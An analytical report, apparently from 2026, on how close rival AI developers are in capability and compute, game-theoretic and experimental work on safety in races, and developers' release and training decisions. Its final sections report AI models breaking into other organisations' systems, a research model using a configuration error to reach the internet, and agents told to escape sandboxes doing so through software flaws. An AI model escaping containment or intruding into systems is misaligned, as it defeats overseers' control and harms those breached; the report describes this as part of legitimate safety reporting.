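Some estimates of training compute are weak. For most open-weight models, Epoch can calculate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. For many closed models, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that similar compute produces similar ability, because the method assumes that it does.

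The figure for GPT-4.5 is one of these, and it is probably too low. Epoch AI separately estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new methods of training models to reason let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep later training at $2 million, and get the same result. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still projected to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion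 in 2025, because so much of it went to experiments.

There is very little public evidence on closed models for 2026. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders can still estimate how many chips a company has.

The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX and serves xAI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 would then have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. It could repeat Grok 4's training run in less than two weeks if it were used for nothing else.

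Google has its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which helps produce them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, which together have the computing power of 2 million H100s. However, Google also rents TPUs to other companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. At least three developers could therefore afford runs far larger than any in the table. It is not known whether their runs are similar in size.

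Total compute may also be a less useful measure than it was, because two companies with equal totals could be using them very differently. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%.

### How close the models' scores are

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

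By Epoch's scores, the lead changed hands nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google took it twice in 2025 but lost it to OpenAI after 16 days the first time and 23 days the second. OpenAI led on every other day between September 2024 and June 2026, mostly with competitors close behind.

Anthropic then passed OpenAI by 0.8 points with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a lead much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. By November, the two highest-scoring models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

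To express the other developers' distance in months, one can take each company's best model and find the first model from anyone that scored at least as high. This is the result for Epoch's data up to mid-August 2026:

| Developer | Best model | ECI | First model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March) | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March) | 5.3 |
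| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 (March) | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (August) | 156.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 155.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 5.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.9 |

Two American companies, xAI and Meta, were about as far behind as DeepSeek. Google's position is probably misleading because Flash is its line of smaller, cheaper models, and Google had released nothing larger since February. The scores are uncertain by about two points either way, equivalent to nearly two months of progress, so the order within the table is not very reliable.

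Epoch also tracks how far open-weight models as a group lag behind closed ones. The lag was about three months in October 2025 (Epoch AI) and has averaged four months since January 2026. But the average gap in scores this year was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two estimates differ because the first is the age of an equally good closed model and the second is based on how far ahead the best closed model has moved. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) uses a different index and calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, when the leader was already 9 points above it.

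AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

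The lag may not have kept narrowing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index. The two institutes used different tests, which could explain the difference.

### Scaling laws

The oldest explanation for this closeness is that every developer works with the same relation between computation and results. Researchers have found that a model's log-perplexity falls predictably as training compute grows:

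L = E + A ÷ C^α

L is the log-perplexity and C is the training compute. E is the part of L that no model could eliminate, and A and α are constants that a developer estimates from small runs. Published values of α are small. If α is 0.05, doubling the compute reduces the avoidable error (L − E) by about 3%, and ten times the compute reduces it by about 11%.

Two companies with equal budgets and equally good methods should therefore get nearly equal models, and one with twice the budget should be only slightly ahead. The relation between budget and capability also lets rival companies make the same forecast of what a larger run will achieve and ask their investors for the same amount of money.

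This fits 2023 and 2024, when the best-known runs were similar in size, but not 2025. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute, and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly equalled Grok 4 with less than a hundredth. Algorithms improve over time, but if the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, the five months between Grok 4 and V3.2 would account for only a 1.6-fold difference in compute.

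The constants in a scaling law depend on a developer's methods, so a company with better methods gets more from each chip. Epoch thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to The Free Press Journal. Scaling laws explain why rivals with the same money and knowledge reach similar capability, but they don't explain why the rivals have the same knowledge.

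### The same chips and the same investors

Nvidia sells each new generation of chips to most of the leading developers at about the same time. The largest training clusters grew from roughly 24,000 A100s in 2022 to 100,000 H100s in 2024, and no company could have built an H100 cluster before Nvidia made the H100. Data centres also limit how quickly developers can scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that even the richest companies need time to build them.

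This keeps any developer from getting too far ahead in scale, but a developer can keep up without buying from Nvidia. Google has twice held the lead using chips it designed itself.

Investors' money also helps followers catch up with a leader. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, if the faster-growing company started at half its rival's spending, it would catch up in about two years and five months.

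Meta's record shows that a rich company can fall far behind the frontier, but can also buy its way back within about a year. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was about seven months behind by Epoch's scores. Meta then had no better model in the index for a year, and by early April 2026 it was almost 19 months behind. Muse Spark, released after Meta had hired many researchers, reduced the gap to less than five months.

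### Copied methods and staff who change jobs

New methods spread quickly. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than o1-preview in January 2025, a little over four months later, and a Google reasoning model did so the next day. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's full o1.

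Researchers can learn a method from a paper, from gossip or by changing employers, and sometimes just knowing that something works is enough. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile. In its clearest example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

Copying also takes time, because a company that learned everything about a rival's model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the smaller Chinese developers, spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they can't be getting all their methods from others.

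The leading companies also gain knowledge from those behind them, because they read DeepSeek's papers and can offer researchers higher salaries. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices in China. Staff movement therefore better explains why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so close to one another than how Chinese companies keep up with a tenth of the compute.

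### How much distillation contributes

Distillation could help more with a shortage of chips, because the leader has already paid for the abilities that the copier wants. DeepSeek tested it by training smaller models on R1's outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
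| Student model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. A company can therefore copy a narrow skill into a small model, but it needs a larger one to copy broad knowledge. Distillation doesn't need much data, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

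Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. This is consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation offsets about half of the American lead in computing power.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation matters less. In *GLM-5.3*, he observes that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2. The company attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning in a wider range of simulated working environments. Developers can't get those environments from a rival model's answers, but Chinese laboratories can buy them, often from the same American data companies that supply American developers.

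Z.ai has a reason not to advertise distillation, so its account of its own methods is weak evidence. But Lambert's point about environments holds for any developer, and Epoch agrees that reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation also cannot explain how Google and Anthropic overtook OpenAI, since a company that only copied OpenAI's models would stay behind OpenAI.

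### Shared benchmarks and release dates

Some of the closeness between developers comes from how people measure capability. According to Lambert, many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Z.ai has a particular incentive to raise its scores because they directly affect its share price. If all developers train for the same tests, their scores will converge even where their abilities do not.

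Developers also watch one another's release dates. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 partly because it was short of time, as Anthropic's models were regularly beating OpenAI's at programming. A larger model would have taken months longer.

Rival developers sometimes release models on the same day, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, but so many models come out that some shared dates are inevitable. Epoch's list has 51 separate releases between 27 January and 13 August 2026. If companies had picked weekdays at random, about eight pairs of rivals would have shared a date, and six did. Companies may still aim for the same week or hurry when they hear of a rival's plans, but the shared dates are not evidence that they do.

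The time between finishing a model and releasing it has a larger effect. Lambert estimates that Z.ai probably takes days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly for safety testing. This difference makes the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Suppose an American company releases a model three months after finishing it, and four months later a Chinese company releases an equally capable model that it finished the same week. The public lag is four months, but the Chinese company reached that level seven months after the American one.

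### Runs just below a legal line

A developer could also choose a scale that keeps its model below a legal threshold. Several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, used between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about half the European Union's threshold.

A shortage of chips explains this better than an attempt to avoid the law. A company that only wanted to stay under the threshold could have used nearly twice as much compute. Epoch also places at least one model from both Alibaba and Z.ai above the threshold. GPT-5's estimated total compute is below 10²⁶, the figure in California's law, but OpenAI released the model five months before that law took effect.

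Public estimates are too imprecise to show whether a developer deliberately stopped short of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch lists 22 more models that it thinks are below that threshold, but it can't be confident that they are. Proving intent would require the developer's internal plans, or at least an exact compute figure and evidence that it had meant to train for longer.

### Where the gaps are wider

Chips are the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Together, these figures give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

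The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. Chinese chips also come with unreliable, poorly documented software, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

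So far, this shortage has not left Chinese models much further behind. Epoch thinks this is because the gap in total compute has probably not changed much, though it lacks good data. It doubts that the gap in ability will narrow in the next two or three years, and expects that gap to widen if the leaders can use their best models more in their own research. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may already be widening.

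Benchmarks can also hide differences. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on public benchmarks could therefore be closer to eight months. Part of the discrepancy between public and private results may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for private tests run them badly.

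CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's result because the best closed models had improved a lot in the preceding months.

People's use of the models suggests instead that open models are catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, despite its high scores. It describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Open models were also cheaper in AISI's tests, where one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

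### How soon the next developer crosses a threshold

If scores on Epoch's index are a fair guide, when one developer reaches a capability threshold in January, a second will pass it by spring and several more by late summer. At least one of those later developers will probably publish its model's weights. According to Epoch, GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

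In 2025, a developer that held back a dangerous model could have delayed public access to similar capabilities by as little as 16 days, if OpenAI was the rival and released its model immediately. If every closed developer held back, the public would have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, which would take four to seven months, judging by the cyber tests.

Those lags are averages from a period of fairly steady progress. AISI warns that they do not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Rivals could take much longer to reach a capability that depends on very large training runs or on methods that a developer has kept secret. A developer deciding whether to wait will not know whether its own capability is one of these.

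## What models and experiments say about safety in a race

When a rival is only months behind, a developer that spends time on safety may lose its lead. Yet drug companies also race one another, and their medicines are mostly safe. In formal models, competition lowers safety only if safety work slows a developer down and coming first is worth much more than coming second. The problem is worse if the developer can let others bear the harm from its accidents.

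### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

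A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.2. The follower can win only if its safety is more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower compares two outcomes:

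value of overtaking = just under s − 0.2

value of losing = s × (1 − e)

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − 0.2 is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ 0.2 ÷ e. For any lead, the most safety the leader can afford is therefore:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With full enmity, the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it, while losing would be worth nothing. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4. The follower then stays behind, because overtaking would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it and losing is worth exactly 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity were 0.2 or lower, the same lead would allow complete safety.

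Neither team wants a disaster, but the leader takes the risk because a more cautious choice would let the follower win with even less safety. Nobody has measured enmity or safety on these scales, so the model can show which changes raise the risk but cannot forecast the risk from a real race.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare whole races by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that capability matters more and that a team gains less by cutting safety. They also vary what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to races with μ = 2.

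| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add risk, partly because the runner-up is more likely to be close behind. But they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

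*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors add risk. It models firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain market size, the firms keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off, which can be rational if a rival's success would leave it even worse off.

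More surprisingly, the table shows that disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome. But when teams already know their own capability, knowing their rivals' as well does not always increase the risk. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, compared with 67% if they also know each other's.

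Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of a race between two states, luck can give victory to the one that is behind:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

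In this model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect dominates in a decisive race, where a small gain in speed almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, extra speed is worth less and openness becomes safer than secrecy. In one case with high enmity, the balance changes at an m of about 6. By this reasoning, OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores could reduce risk if luck plays a large part in the race, but increase it if rivals learned from the scores that they were close and that a small lead would decide the race.

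Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong. At that point it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Such cases make the mechanism plausible but do not test it, because the authors chose them to fit the model.

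In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. A cautious state still gives up just as much speed, but its safety now depends partly on its rival. If both states contribute equally to the danger, enmity is total, and neither knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's choice mattered. This version is closer to AI, where developers behind the leader also release powerful models.

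### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

In these models, a careless winner suffers only if a disaster happens. In most industries, courts, regulators and customers also punish carelessness. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug makers do not skimp on safety, even though they too gain by reaching the market early. They think the most plausible answer is that drug makers suffer more of the consequences when a product fails than AI developers do. A drug maker can lose lawsuits, regulatory approval and its reputation. Together these pressures set a minimum level of safety, and companies compete without going below it.

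The three authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that each of these pressures was weaker for AI companies. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators struggle to measure it. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant rated as dangerous by a court's biased software. A lawsuit can't recover more than a company and its insurers can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

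The European Union and California have since added legal duties. But California's maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it, compared with up to 3% in the EU.

Askell and colleagues also work out when a company would choose to be careful. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Being careful is rational if:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

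The company's payoff is a if both companies are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it is careless, and d if both are careless.

As a made-up example, let a be 8, b be 0, c be 9 and d be 4. Both companies would rather be careful together (8) than careless together (4). But each does better by being careless whatever the other does, so no amount of trust helps. Suppose a regulator fines carelessness by 2, which reduces c to 7 and d to 2. Being careful becomes rational for a company that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will be careful too. With a fine of 5, being careful is always better and trust no longer matters.

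Each term in the inequality suggests a way to encourage cooperation. Companies can raise p by letting others see what they do, which builds trust. Customers who pay more for safe products raise a. Protecting a careful company from being overtaken raises b, and fines lower both c and d. Close competition discourages cooperation, because a company that breaks an agreement is then more likely to take the lead.

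Real companies also compete repeatedly, so one that breaks an agreement on one model can expect its rivals to retaliate on the next. This makes cooperation easier than in a game played only once. This advantage disappears if companies believe that the next model will decide the whole race.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed data from 338 participants, recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

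The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

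A player can beat an opponent who is always safe by making just one unsafe choice. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, that choice carries a 6.7% chance of a setback and raises the player's prize from a shared 50 units to the full 100. But if both players are unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 27 units, compared with 59 if both are always safe.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The rate was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

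The best predictor of a participant's choice was the opponent's previous move. In an even race, participants who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. This would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, which would turn a 50% chance into 43%. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those ahead had a slightly higher estimated chance of choosing it again. The findings on position and on opponents both come from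 analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less safe, because every participant had a rival. People playing alone for the same prize might have chosen Unsafe just as often. In the 10% group, being unsafe was reasonable, since two players who were always unsafe could expect slightly more (about 61 units each) than two who were always safe.

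Generalizing from these players to AI companies is even harder. The players were anonymous individuals playing for a few pounds, with no regulators, customers or colleagues to object. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so when the risk was high, staying just behind could be the better strategy. A developer can't escape a global catastrophe by coming second. The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's carelessness, which matters for AI if executives do the same.

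### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Some safety work, such as months of testing before a release, slows developers down. But Askell and colleagues note that safety work can also contribute to development, and customers may pay more for a model they can rely on. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the leader with a 0.2 lead and full enmity could choose safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Halving the amount by which safety work slows development would therefore have the same effect as doubling the lead.

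So far, AI development has not been winner-take-all. The lead has changed hands often, and companies that lost it kept attracting customers and investors. Askell and colleagues cite researchers who argue that later entrants in other industries often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' mistakes and spending. AI development may also have no finish line. Under these conditions, enmity as the model defines it should be low, and so should the pressure to cut safety.

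That could change if self-improving AI turned a short lead into a permanent one. Developers' behaviour depends on whether they expect this, since a company that believes the next year will settle the race has reason to act on that belief even if it is wrong.

The assumption that a disaster harms everyone equally fits human extinction, but few lesser harms. If criminals use an AI system to attack a hospital, the patients suffer much more than the developer. A company that expects to survive an accident has less reason to be careful than the teams in the race model, so the race model may be too optimistic on this point. An accident can also hurt careful companies, for example by leading to strict rules for the whole industry. This gives careful companies a reason to want their rivals regulated.

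The teams also know exactly how risky their choices are, which no AI developer does. A company that overestimates its safeguards can take more risk than it intends, and better incentives would not correct the overestimate.

### Policies that follow from the models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. They suggest merging groups, running joint projects, sharing discoveries, and steering research towards methods where cutting safety gains little speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation can help in some circumstances, as can limits on resources, binding commitments by firms, and the entry of a cautious public developer. Neither model includes the harm from concentrating so much power in a few hands, so a merger of the leading laboratories might be a bad idea even if it improved safety in both models.

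The models also don't clearly support limiting computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market.

The work of Emery-Xu and colleagues supports disclosing developers' capabilities when luck plays a large part in the race and keeping them private when small leads decide it. To apply this, a regulator would have to know which kind of race was under way. Complete ignorance of capabilities is safest in theory, but it is no longer possible for AI companies because anyone can test the models they release.

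*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact between rival states in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to such a pact only while it gains from it. The sharing would reduce what the lagging state loses by holding back, but the United States would have to share technology with China while trying to restrict Chinese access to chips.

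Askell and colleagues favour penalising carelessness through liability and regulation, and making cooperation easier through joint safety research and outside oversight. The experiment gives some support for oversight, because people who match a rival's unsafe choices might stop if they could see that the rival was being careful. Industry agreements can also help, but they seem to need government backing. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry institute, and observers generally consider this programme more successful than a similar one among chemical companies. One likely reason is that the nuclear programme has an agreement with a federal regulator, which can monitor it and impose real penalties.

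## What developers did when safety and speed conflicted

Developers' actual decisions are better evidence of how they behave than formal models or a game played for small prizes. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude chatbot and decided not to release it. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei worried about the consequences and did not want to set off a race to build bigger, perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway.

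The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic made it voluntarily, without an accident to prompt it. Amodei later told TIME that he suspected it was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic's waiting did not stop other developers. The setback was temporary, though, and by March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

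### Where safety gave way

Google and xAI, which had both signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, each released a model in 2025 before publishing its model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, called the release experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its card six weeks later. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results at launch.

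Google had an obvious reason to hurry. Its leads on Epoch AI's index that year lasted only two or three weeks, so waiting three weeks for a document could have used up a whole lead. Neither company was visibly penalized for being late. People used these models for weeks before outsiders could judge the testing, though a late card does not prove that anyone skipped a test.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on those requirements, but it is not an example of a developer compromising safety unless OpenAI uses it.

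In 2023, Anthropic committed to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the tests meant to give early warning of them, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic left the dropped commitment out of its main list of changes, though a marked-up copy of the policy on the same page showed it. Opus 4 still got the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, so the dropped commitment affected preparation for later models.

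The larger concession came in February 2026, when Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such promises no longer made sense for one company "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, accepts his reasoning and finds it worrying that the pledge failed as soon as it became a disadvantage, without anyone acting in bad faith.

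More money was also at stake. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge in September 2023. In the month it dropped the pledge, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Tech Trenches does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

Kaplan's argument works best for dangers that any leading developer could cause. If four other models can already help someone make a pathogen, withholding a fifth changes little. The argument is weaker for dangers that come from a developer's own systems, such as the theft of its weights or an agent that attacks outside computers, because a pause reduces those dangers regardless of what rivals do. A pause would also slightly slow rivals who learn from the leader's models. But a long enough pause would still let a more careless company take the lead, and the old pledge had no time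 limit.

### Releases that developers held back

Three days after xAI launched Grok 4, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, which had been due the following week. It was the second delay that summer. He said that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI had to fix any problems before release because it could not recall the weights afterward. It released the model on 5 August 2025, about three and a half weeks after the postponement.

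In April 2026, Anthropic made one of its most cautious decisions when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Its written rules were weaker by then, because it had dropped its pause pledge two months earlier and its framework no longer had a threshold for cyberattack.

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June and OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 are weaker evidence of how the companies weigh safety against speed, because the government caused both. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was "forced" to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found abilities like those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

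### Pauses in training

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Developers then began to hold back training as well as releases.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The August pause followed the breach of Hugging Face, and another in September was OpenAI's second in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

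In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company told teams of AI agents to try to escape from their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they run. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which they used to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

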